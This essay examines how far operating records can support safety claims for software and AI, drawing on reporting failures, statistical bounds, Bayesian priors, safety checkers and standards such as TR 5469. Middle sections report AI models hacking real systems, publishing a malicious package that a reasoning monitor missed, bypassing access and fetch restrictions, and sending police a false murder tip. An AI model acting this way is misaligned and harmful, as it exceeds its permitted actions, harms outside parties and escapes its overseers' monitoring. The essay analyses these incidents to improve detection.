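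Software glitches often vanish after a restart, and Analog Devices points out that people are used to tolerating them. A technician who restarts a frozen controller and finds that it works may see no reason to report the failure. If the technician does send the controller back, the manufacturer may not be able to reproduce the fault.

People also tend not to report failures that had no consequences. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of a sensor that briefly shows a false temperature spike in a chemical reactor. If the safety function fails to respond, no harm follows, because the reactor was never too hot. But the function would presumably also have failed if the spike had been real, so the event is evidence about its reliability.

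Manufacturers can also overestimate how much their units are used, because some units may sit in storage as spares and others may run for only part of the day. Suppose a manufacturer ships 10,000 units, of which 2,000 are spares and the rest run for eight hours a day. If the manufacturer assumes that all 10,000 run around the clock, it overstates the operating hours by a factor of 3.75.

Many manufacturers hear about failures mainly through warranty returns. If the warranty lasts 18 months and the product runs for ten years, returns cover only 15% of its life. If customers send back half the units that fail under warranty and none after that, the manufacturer hears of about 7.5% of failures, assuming a constant failure rate. Counting only the hours under warranty raises d, the fraction of failures reported, to 50% but cuts the hours counted by 85%. The resulting bound on the failure rate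 is the same, but the manufacturer no longer has to assume that older units fail at the same rate as new ones.

### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25, the radiation therapy machine with the keystroke fault, had a predecessor called the Therac-20. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published a detailed investigation of the accidents in 1993, report that the Therac-20's software had the same fault. It injured no one because the Therac-20 also had hardware interlocks that blocked the beam independently of the software. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew on a Therac-20 whenever a new class of students began using it and made typing mistakes, and stopped blowing once the students had gained experience. The blown fuses looked like a nuisance, and nobody recognised that they were caused by a software fault that could kill a patient on a machine without the interlocks.

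The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), did not carry all of these protections over to the Therac-25 and relied more on software. Operators saw so many error messages that they stopped treating them as signs of danger. One clinic reported about 40 on some days.

News of the first overdoses did not reach other users. The first three happened in Georgia in June 1985, in Ontario that July and in Washington State in December. In March 1986 a machine in Tyler, Texas, overdosed a patient, and the hospital's physicist asked AECL about earlier cases. AECL replied that it knew of none, although it had investigated the Ontario accident itself. The hospital found nothing wrong and put the machine back into service, and within days the machine overdosed another patient. Congress did not require US hospitals to report such injuries to the FDA until 1990.

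Schäbe and Braband estimated 100,000 treatments, half of them before the first overdose, by assuming that the 11 machines ran for a total of 20 machine-years, with 250 working days a year and 20 patients a day. They count each treatment as an operating hour, which credits the machines with too much operating time, because 20 machine-years at eight hours a day would be only 40,000 hours.

Their treatment count can also be used to estimate the effect of the missing reports. At a steady rate, the machines would have given about 75,000 treatments by March 1986. A hospital that believed there had been no overdoses would have calculated a 95% upper bound of 1 in 25,000 on the probability of an overdose per treatment. With the three earlier overdoses included, the chi-squared formula gives about 1 in 9,700. The difference is modest, but a hospital that knew of three similar injuries would probably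 have kept the machine out of service until somebody found the cause. Schäbe and Braband acknowledge that their calculation assumes a working system for handling complaints, which AECL evidently lacked.

### What a formal reporting system needs

A reporting system needs a written definition of failure, or one site will log a frozen screen and another will ignore it. For each unit, Schäbe and Braband want records of the time in use, the periods out of service and the date it was retired. Each failure report also needs the software version and the conditions at the time. Without these, nobody can tell which configuration failed or whether it was running in its intended environment. Sites should report at regular intervals even when they have had no failures, since silence could otherwise mean either that nothing went wrong or that nobody is keeping the log.

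The organisation that makes the claim usually collects the data, so it has a conflict of interest. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer, proposed a remedy in a 2013 reply to Ladkin on the safety engineers' mailing list. Before a company could use any software in a safety system, independent auditors would have to certify its process for recording failures and software changes. They would repeat the audit every year.

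The company would also report every failure, software change and unforeseen change in the environment to an independent assessor. The assessor would decide whether the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough, was still valid. If it was not, the owner would have to ensure safety by other means or withdraw the system. This would be expensive, but it would give the owner a reason to be careful, because the owner would bear the cost of a false proven-in-use claim.

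### Wrong answers that look right

Anyone who checks a failed pressure trip can see that the valve stayed open, but a wrong drug dose from a language model is harder to spot because it usually appears as a plausible number in a fluent sentence. Many users ask because they don't know the answer, so they would struggle to notice the mistake. If the patient gets worse, people may blame the illness instead of the dose.

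Suppose an assistant's users notice and report 1 in 1,000 of its dangerous mistakes. If the assistant completes 30 million tasks without such a report, they count as only 30,000 tasks, and the 95% upper bound on its rate of dangerous mistakes is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10 million. Poor detection can therefore remove much of the advantage AI services get from their volume of use. The 1 in 1,000 figure is only an illustration, but an operator who relies on complaints would struggle to show that the true reporting rate is higher.

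Operators also seldom define in advance what a dangerous failure would be. The pressure trip fails dangerously if the pressure is above the limit and the inlet valve does not close. A general-purpose assistant has no comparable specification. If it declines to advise somebody who may have swallowed poison, one reviewer could log a safe refusal and another a dangerous failure. Two companies could therefore report very different failure rates for the same model.

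### Searching the transcripts

A company can search its stored transcripts for failures instead of waiting for complaints. Anthropic has done this on a large scale since several of its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet.

Anthropic describes the search in an assessment of September 2026. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, which the company disclosed on 30 July. But the scan had missed a set of transcripts from sessions that also had internet access, which in August turned out to contain a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no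 others of similar or worse severity.

This is a serious effort, and finding all four incidents again is encouraging, but it is a weak measurement of d. Catching four out of four shows only that the detection rate is above 47% at 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as with the 30 planted failures. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than unknown ones would be.

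The organisations whose systems the models entered did not reliably report failures either. According to the news site Forkast, two of the three organisations affected by the incidents disclosed in July noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring tools would have caught the three main incidents. New monitors that can block actions while the model is working reliably caught this kind of behaviour, and the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious case, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. The model had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to classify the incident as causing no real harm.

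In that case, the reasoning that led to the harmful action also kept the monitor from detecting it. This is a worse problem than a low but constant d, because the monitor could perform well on ordinary mistakes and still miss the most dangerous ones. A test with planted failures would reveal the weakness only if some of those failures came with equally persuasive reasoning.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

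In October, Anthropic disclosed a series of milder cases that it had found in its evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
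- Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026 it reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and submitted a tip claiming it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the website contained no description of the perpetrator.

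Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. It alerted the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), though Anthropic's own report gives 8 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and that the police found it in their records only after Anthropic contacted them.

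Like the interlocks on the Therac-20, the spam filter prevented harm, but it also meant that nobody at the receiving end saw a reason to report a failure. A simple log of completed tasks would probably have listed the run as a success. A count made at the end of August would have shown no failure for this run, which is a reason to leave the most recent months out of a claim until there has been time to discover their failures.

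It is also debatable whether the model broke its rules. According to Bot Mutiny, the instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, personal data and destructive submissions, but did not forbid sending a form. A reviewer could argue that a false murder tip is destructive, while an automated check based on the list might well have let it through. Apparently nobody writing the rules had thought of a false police report, so this type of failure was not defined until after it happened.

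Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also built tools that blocked all the described cases in tests. Those tests include only cases already found, so they can't show how many similar cases the tools would miss.

### Use that the provider cannot inspect

Anthropic could at least look for these failures, because the models were working in its own evaluations and projects. Customers' use is harder to examine. Some business customers' contracts stop the provider from keeping their conversations, often for good reasons such as medical confidentiality. A company that publishes a model's weights doesn't see what happens when people run the model on their own computers.

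Use under confidentiality contracts should not count towards the record unless the customer has its own detection system and shares the results. If these contracts cover 40% of a service's tasks, the provider has to base its claim on the other 60%. A busy service would still have plenty of data. The bigger problem is that the customers who most want confidentiality, such as hospitals and banks, may also have the most dangerous tasks, in which case the remaining record doesn't represent the environment where the claim matters most.

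Customers could still report failures without revealing whole conversations. A hospital could have its own staff review a random sample of answers and send the provider only the number checked, the number of dangerous errors and the configuration. Random sampling also avoids the bias of complaints, because reviewers look at answers that nobody had suspected. But the sample has to be large, because if reviewers check 1% of the answers, d is only 1% for the service as a whole, even if they recognise every dangerous error in the sample.

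### What reporting laws require

Laws can force companies to report failures they would prefer to keep quiet. The table sets out the incident-reporting rules in three AI laws as of early December 2026.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national market surveillance authorities | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply, which EU negotiators agreed in 2026 to postpone to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
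| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
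| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, to the state | Broadly similar to California | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

High-risk systems under the EU Act include AI used in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and AI safety components in certain products. A separate article has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. California defines "catastrophic risk" as events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

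The Philadelphia tip would probably not qualify under any of the three laws, because it injured nobody and was not close to catastrophic. Even the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published seems to fall outside California's definition, because it caused no known physical injury and Anthropic found no evidence that the model had tried to evade oversight. The EU's definition is broader and includes indirect harm and harm to property, but it still mostly requires that harm has occurred. In functional safety, by contrast, a trip that fails to close the valve counts as a dangerous failure even if the relief valve protects the vessel.

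The deadlines also start only when the company becomes aware of the incident or decides that one has occurred. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police nine or ten days after it discovered the tip. That would have met a 15-day deadline, although 81 days had passed since the model submitted the tip. A company doesn't have to report failures it hasn't detected, so these rules do little to raise d. They could even discourage a company from looking closely for failures, though ignoring them would risk lawsuits and a damaged reputation.

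Calculating a failure rate also requires the total amount of use, and none of these reporting duties requires companies to state how many tasks the model had completed or how many hours it had run. California keeps individual reports out of its public records and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Other companies that use the same model may therefore learn little about what went wrong, much like the hospitals that used the Therac-25.

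Incident reports can still disprove a claim, since a single dangerous failure ends a record of failure-free use. The absence of reports is much weaker evidence in a claim's favor. If 1 in 1,000 dangerous failures causes enough harm to be reportable, a record based on these reports has a d of at most 0.1%, even if every company detects all such harm and reports it as the law requires.

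## What an imperfect record can still support

Few AI systems will ever have a record that meets all five conditions. A record that falls short can still support a claim, but usually a much weaker one. Engineers can strengthen the claim with other evidence, or put a simple safeguard around the AI so that its record doesn't need to support as strong a claim.

### One record with all its corrections

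The following invented case shows how the corrections combine. An AI agent checks maintenance plans for chemical plants and approves each plan or sends it back. It fails dangerously if it approves an unsafe plan, for example one that takes a vessel's pressure trip and relief valve out of service together. The agent has completed one million runs, and nobody has recorded a dangerous failure. Its operator wants to offer it to a new group of plants, which would send it 50,000 plans a day.

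A fifth of the runs used the present configuration, and 30% of those resemble the new plants' plans. Staff would have noticed only half of any dangerous failures.

| Correction | Share that counts | Effective runs | 95% upper bound on dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 1,000,000 | 3 per million |
| Present configuration | One fifth | 200,000 | 15 per million |
| Similar to the intended use | 30% | 60,000 | 50 per million |
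| Failures that staff would notice | Half | 30,000 | 100 per million |

The corrected bound is 1 in 10,000, about 33 times weaker than the bound from the raw count. At 50,000 plans a day, it allows up to five dangerous approvals a day, compared with about one a week under the raw count. The agent may be far better than that, but nobody could tell from this record. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, as in Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the agent has a 38% chance of getting through its first day at the new plants without a dangerous failure, compared with 95% under the raw count.

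Each percentage has to describe the runs that remain after the previous step. For example, 30% of all the runs might resemble the new plants' plans, but only 5% of those with the present configuration might. The operator would then have 5,000 effective runs instead of 30,000.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If plans arrive in batches of ten near-identical copies, and both the agent and the staff treat every copy in a batch alike, the 30,000 effective runs count as only 3,000. The bound then weakens to 1 in 1,000, or up to 50 dangerous approvals a day.

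### Starting with a chance that there is no fault

These bounds don't account for anything people knew about the software before its first run. Bayesian inference uses that knowledge to set a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then updates the prior using the record. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) uses a prior that includes some probability that the software has no dangerous fault at all, and so would never fail dangerously however long it ran.

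Suppose a company has designed 100 controllers. Half have no dangerous fault, and each of the others fails on 1 demand in 1,000. After 3,000 demands each, all 50 faultless controllers have a clean record, but only about 5% of the faulty ones do, or 2.5 on average. A clean record therefore raises the probability that a controller has no dangerous fault from 50% to 95% (50 out of 52.5). The chance that a controller with a clean record fails on its next demand is about 1 in 21,000. Without the assumption that half the controllers have no dangerous fault, 3,000 demands without a failure would support only an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on that chance.

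This result depends on the assumption that faulty controllers fail on 1 demand in 1,000, a rate nobody would know in practice. The table shows the results for other rates.

| Failure probability if there is a fault | Chance of a fault after 3,000 clean demands | Chance of a failure in the next 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| 1 in 3,400 | 29% | 17% |
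| 1 in 10,000 | 43% | 11% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.15% |

A fault that causes frequent failures would already have shown itself, and one that hardly ever causes a failure does little harm. The worst case lies in between, at about 1 in 3,400. Strigini and Povyakalo write the chance of surviving m more demands after n clean ones as

R = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

where P is the prior probability of no dangerous fault and q is the failure probability if there is one. They prove that, for a given P, no other prior gives a lower result than this one with the worst value of q. An assessor therefore needs to justify only P. If P is 50%, the chance of getting through as many demands again is at least 83%, and if P is 90%, it is at least 97%. With Littlewood and Strigini's prior it was 50%.

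A single dangerous failure invalidates the argument, because it proves that the software has a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, since when a supposedly faultless product fails, people normally take it out of service and look for the cause.

### Assuming the worst prior

Conservative Bayesian inference means finding the worst prior that fits an assessor's stated beliefs. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed the idea for cases where an expert has only a partial belief about a system. For example, the expert might be 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 and have no opinion about how the remaining 20% is distributed.

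The alternative is to invent the missing details, which can produce a prior that looks cautious but isn't. Suppose an assessor gives the controller a 50% chance of having no fault and otherwise treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A faulty controller would then fail on half of all demands on average, which seems very pessimistic. But almost any such controller would have failed within 3,000 demands, so a clean record nearly rules out a fault. The calculated chance of a failure in the next 3,000 demands is about 1 in 6,000, compared with 17% under the worst-case prior.

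A strong prior can greatly shorten the record a claim needs. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, give figures for self-driving cars. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more deaths per mile than the average American driver. An assessor who started with a very strong prior, 90% confidence that the cars were 100 times safer than that driver, would still need 69 million.

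The method is conservative only relative to the evidence and statistical model it uses. Salako and Muhammad show this for their driving monitor, which can miss a necessary intervention or make a needless one. For a monitor that had made two errors, they compared a calculation that combines both kinds of error with one that treats them separately. As correct decisions accumulated, confidence rose in the combined calculation but stayed at zero in the separate one.

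In an analysis that allowed for some doubt that outcomes are independent, confidence rose at first as the clean record grew and then fell towards zero, because a long clean run may be one streak of related successes rather than many independent ones. The operator of the maintenance agent therefore cannot show that its batches are independent by collecting more of them, and needs evidence that the plans really differ.

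### Where a prior could come from

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two ways to estimate the probability that software has no dangerous fault. A company may have used the same process for a series of similar products that all proved sound, or it may know from experience what share of faults its checks catch. Both are hard to use even for ordinary software, because nobody can be certain that the earlier products had no faults. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposes experiments to test whether following a standard justifies confidence that software has no faults.

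Expert judgement varies a great deal. Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* describes a panel of twelve experts who estimated the failure probability of the same system and revised their estimates after discussion. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The average estimates of the other nine spanned two or three orders of magnitude.

For a large neural network, the prior probability of no dangerous fault would be close to zero. Earlier language models all made mistakes, so they give no evidence that the development process can produce a faultless one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* assumes that the rate of fatal failures in self-driving cars has a lower limit above zero, and treats "safe enough" as the goal instead of perfection. However, the maker of a flame detector that uses a very small network with only a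 few inputs could test it thoroughly enough to argue for a substantial prior probability of no dangerous fault.

An assessor of a larger network can instead state a prior belief that its failure rate is low. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) suggests supporting this belief with generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a network performs on new data than on its training data. These bounds usually assume that the new data come from the same source as the training data, so the assessor must again show that the environments match. For large networks, the bounds also tend to be far too loose to support a safety target.

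The remaining doubt about a system can matter more than the confidence in it, whatever the source of that confidence. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) imagined that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most 1 flight in 10 million, while the other 10% have one on 1 flight in 100. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the bad models. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where thorough assessments before operation turned out to be badly wrong. An assessor of an AI system should therefore ask how bad the system could be if the favourable evidence is misleading. Even a short operating record helps here, because it makes the very worst possibilities unlikely.

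### Counting the remaining faults

Engineers can also work from an estimate of how many faults the software contains. Bishop's rescaling method starts from the bound N/(eT) on the failure rate, where N is the number of faults at the start and T is the period of use. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) extends this bound to predict how likely a program is to keep running without a failure. Because the developers fix each fault as it appears, the record can include failures, and T does not restart after each fix. A maker that releases firmware repairs every six months could therefore count all its hours of use, whereas on Schäbe and Braband's strict view it would usually lose them.

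The bound assumes that every fix is perfect and doesn't affect the remaining faults. If the developers typically need four failures to find a fault, only a quarter of the time T counts. The bound is also an average. With one fault of the worst kind, there is a 37% chance that the fault remains after T and causes failures at a rate of 1/T, and a 63% chance that it is gone.

With one fault at the start, the program has at least a 75% chance of running for another T without failing. With two faults the minimum is 56%, and with five it is 24%. If there is only a 10% chance that any fault exists, the minimum rises to 97.5%, close to Strigini and Povyakalo's 97%. Bishop and Bloomfield acknowledge that it is hard to be sure of N, particularly when the estimate is below one.

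For a neural network, N has no clear meaning, because developers cannot find and fix its mistakes one by one as they can in ordinary code. Even if N were given a value, the bound would depend heavily on the number chosen. With 30,000 effective runs, the bound for the maintenance agent would be 1 in 82,000 for one dangerous fault and 1 in 820 for 100. The method is better suited to the ordinary code around the model, such as the program that reads the plans and passes them on.

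### From past operation to a larger release

Bishop and colleagues (2022) use Strigini and Povyakalo's result to plan gradual releases. They calculate a "confidence horizon", which is how much further a system can run before the chance of an accident exceeds a chosen limit. For a limit of 5%, the horizon depends on the prior as follows.

| Prior probability of no dangerous fault | Horizon, as a multiple of past accident-free use |
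|---|---|
| 7% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 90% | 3 |
| 92% | 5 |

If a prior of 92% were justified for the maintenance agent, its 30,000 effective runs would give a horizon of 150,000 plans, or three days at the new plants. If staff still noticed half of all dangerous failures and recorded none in those three days, the operator would gain another 75,000 effective runs. The horizon would then grow to 525,000 plans, or more than ten days, so a cautious release can produce the evidence for a larger one.

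Expanding a fleet too quickly shortens the horizon. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company tests five self-driving vehicles for two years in a closed environment such as a mine. With a prior of 92%, the testing supports another ten years of operation with the same five vehicles. If the company instead adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon falls to about ten months before it starts to grow again. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months.

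As with any operating record, the system and the way it is used must stay the same. Early use must also be typical of later use, which is hard to achieve in a small trial because one test vehicle cannot visit every region where the fleet will drive. Bishop and colleagues think these conditions may well hold for vehicles on closed sites. For mass-market cars on public roads, they expect the method to work only for short periods between upgrades.

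They do not expect assessors to have much confidence that a complex learned system has no faults. They rely instead on the belief that its failure probability is too small to matter over the period being assessed, based on simulation, track tests, checks of the safety monitors and experience with similar systems. In their example, the assessor is 80% confident that a car has no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, a rate low enough to treat as zero for the first million kilometres of testing.

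The maintenance agent's operator would need a much stronger belief. For the agent to contribute less than 1% to the risk over 150,000 plans, its failure probability would have to be below about 1 in 15 million. The operator would have to be 92% sure of that in advance, although the agent's record supports only a claim of 1 in 10,000. Tests of a language model could not justify such confidence, so for this agent the method mainly shows how much the operator would have to assume.

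### From an old version or environment to a new one

After a change, operators often either reuse an old record in full or discard it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much of the record should count when an assessor believes the new situation is probably no worse than the old one.

In one example, a self-driving car has operated in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer. The claim is that in summer it will fail in at most 1 in 1,000 situations. Difficult situations make up 14% of situations in winter and 9% in summer, so the assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least as safe in summer. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 situations.

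With no winter record, the worst-case confidence in the claim is 84% after 200 summer situations without a failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises it to 90%. About 120 extra summer situations would have the same effect, so each winter situation counts, on average, for roughly an eighth of a summer one. Longer winter records add less and less, because the assessor's own figures of 80% and 90% limit how much confidence the winter record can give.

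In this example only the environment changes, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates for later work. Other studies apply similar reasoning to changes in the system. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) considers a vehicle that its makers have improved. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) adds a prior probability that the system has no faults.

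This approach might let the maintenance agent's operator use its 800,000 runs with earlier configurations as partial evidence for the new version. The new version only needs a total chance of dangerous failure no higher than before, so an update could still qualify even if it gets a few plans wrong that earlier versions got right.

Evidence for that belief is hard to find. The operator could compare both versions on the same 10,000 plans, but if each version fails dangerously on 1 plan in 10,000, the comparison would probably show at most one dangerous failure from each. Ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong date, would be much more common, but a version that makes fewer of them is not necessarily less likely to approve a dangerous plan.

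### A simple safety function around the AI

Engineers can also need less evidence from the AI's record if they add a separate safety function that is simple enough to verify. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby worked out the mathematics for systems with two channels. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter that summarises their argument, describes a complex Channel A that does the normal work and a very simple Channel B that only has to bring the system to a safe state if A fails dangerously.

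Engineers normally can't multiply the failure probabilities of two programs, because both may fail on the same difficult inputs, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this by using a different probability for B. Let p_A be the chance that A fails on a demand, and p_B the chance that B is imperfect, meaning that it contains any dangerous fault at all. A perfect B copes with every demand, including those that defeat A. If B is imperfect, they assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does. The chance that the whole system fails on a demand is then at most

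p_A × p_B

An assessor doesn't know either value and has to estimate both. The estimates could be wrong together, for instance if the engineers misunderstood a requirement and built the mistake into both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that a common cause defeats both:

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates. In the chapter's example, both are 1 in 1,000 and C is 1 in 100,000, the lowest value the British nuclear industry lets anyone claim. The result is about 1.1 in 100,000. Showing this from a record alone at 95% confidence would take roughly 270,000 failure-free demands.

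For the maintenance agent, Channel B could be a short program that blocks any approved plan that takes both protections off the same vessel. Suppose the plants can tolerate this mistake in 1 plan in 50,000, because their own engineers also review the plans. Without the checker, the agent would need 150,000 effective runs to show that it meets this limit, five times what it has. If the checker has a 99% chance of being perfect and C is 1 in 100,000, the agent can fail on 1 plan in 1,000, and showing that takes only 3,000 effective runs.

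With the agent's actual bound of 1 in 10,000, the combined figure is about 1.1 in 100,000, or one dangerous approval every two days. The formula uses an average, so using the upper bound is cautious. The common cause now accounts for most of the risk, so a longer record for the agent would hardly reduce it.

This approach needs only a moderate failure rate for the neural network, which an operating record can realistically support. The strong prior belief in freedom from faults applies to the checker, not the network, and engineers can justify it with formal proof, thorough testing and the usual development rules. Some doubt remains, because the proof tools may be unsound or the specification may be wrong or incomplete. According to the chapter, a 1 in 1,000 chance of imperfection is arguable for a suitable checker (Channel B).

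The system must also have a safe state that the checker can always reach. A blocked plan can wait for an engineer, but a car in fast traffic may have no equally safe option. Bishop and colleagues think a monitor for a vehicle on a closed site could be simple enough to have a high probability of being faultless. They would not claim this for a monitor on public roads, where dangerous situations are harder to detect and resolve.

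The checker reduces the risk only for dangers that its rules describe. It will let through a plan that specifies the wrong gasket material, so for that kind of mistake the agent's record has to be good enough on its own. The checker's information must also be independent of the agent. If the checker relies on the agent's list of the valves in a plan, both will miss any valve left off that list. The checker should therefore take its list from the plant's equipment database and permit system.

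## Operating history in AI safety standards and safety cases

Software reliability researchers devised most of these methods for using an imperfect operating record. Standards committees and safety researchers have written guidance specifically for AI, but it mostly treats operating history as a check on other evidence.

### Proven in use in TR 5469

The three classes of AI technology in the draft third edition of IEC 61508 come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The report covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions. It contains no requirements, but Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts treat even informative documents as guidance on the profession's practice. The Bureau of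 Indian Standards (2024) has adopted the text unchanged as an Indian national standard with the same title.

Clause 6 also classifies AI by how people use it. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes six usage levels. At level A1, the AI makes automated decisions in a safety system. At level D, the AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, so an operating record matters far more at level A1.

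TR 5469 has no clause devoted to proven in use. Clause 8.7 covers the maturity of the technology, clause 9.5 covers monitoring and incident feedback, and Annex A considers which techniques from IEC 61508-3 apply to AI. But according to Flehmig and colleagues, the document suggests adapting proven in use to AI for specific products with clearly restricted functions. The suggested evidence is essentially what clause 7.4.10 of IEC 61508-2 requires, so a learned model faces the same difficulties in providing it as under Route 2S. Flehmig and colleagues call applying proven in use directly to AI "an open question".

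The introduction to TR 5469 describes another problem with models that keep learning in service. They see common cases most often, so further training can improve how they handle those cases while making them worse at rare but critical ones. Their behaviour also moves away from what engineers tested. In a proven-in-use claim, the item would therefore change while the record is being collected, and may get worse in the situations with the fewest recorded examples.

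Flehmig and colleagues chose other methods for their system, which forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship takes on fuel. A conventional controller stops the refuelling if the hydrogen reaches the lowest concentration that can burn. The AI only warns the operators earlier, so it belongs at level D, where developers may let a model learn in service. The data came from 22 hydrogen releases in a test channel and 10 in simulations. None came from a ship, so the system has no operating history, but at level D the emergency shutdown does not depend on one.

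### Ladkin's oracles

Ladkin objects to TR 5469's description of an AI system as a model that contains knowledge and a conventional algorithm that queries it, for example to make a prediction. He calls such a model an oracle, or an "oracular subsystem". A network that classifies medical scans as normal or not would be an example.

This description does not fit adaptive control, one of the first safety-related uses of neural networks. In the early 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter in which a network adjusted the control commands so that the pilot could fly normally even if the aircraft lost some control surfaces. Instead of answering queries, the network produces output that moves the aircraft, and the aircraft's response becomes part of the network's next input.

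According to TR 5469, the algorithm has no safety role of its own, and engineers can often handle it with the existing principles of IEC 61508. But in the F-15, the AI is the controller, and a wrong command can cause an accident. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 will not adequately address adaptive controllers.

His complaint that TR 5469 defines neither "model" nor "algorithm" is minor, and the published edition does define "AI model" in clause 3.16. His main point is sound, and it also affects how people should count operating experience. A query and its answer make a natural trial, such as one picture and its label for an image classifier. A flight controller's output affects its next input, so one trial has to last at least a whole flight. At 50 corrections a second, 1,000 flying hours contain 180 million corrections but only 500 two-hour flights. If the network also learns in flight and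 keeps what it has learned, even those flights are not repeated trials of the same item.

Ladkin suggests describing models by their precision, accuracy and traceability. A model is precise if the questions put to it have definite answers, accurate if its answers agree with the real world, and traceable if it can give a chain of reasoning that justifies them. The scan reader is imprecise because "normal" has no sharp boundary, but it can still be accurate. Evidence of its accuracy has to come from experience, expert opinion and patient outcomes. So Ladkin accepts experience as evidence about an oracle, although he is strict about proven-in-use claims. The safety analysis has to establish which queries the system will make and whether the model answers them accurately, which amounts to knowing the operational profile.

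He also cites research showing that some networks turn out differently when developers train them on the same data in a different order. A developer that retrains on the original data may therefore get a different model, and cannot assume that the first model's operating history applies to it.

### The planned successor

ISO and the IEC are developing TR 5469 into a technical specification, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. They began it as a single document, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, but ended that project in May 2024 and divided the work into three parts. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, describes requirements for use with existing functional safety standards. Part 2, as proposed in BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, gives guidance, and Part 3 gives examples.

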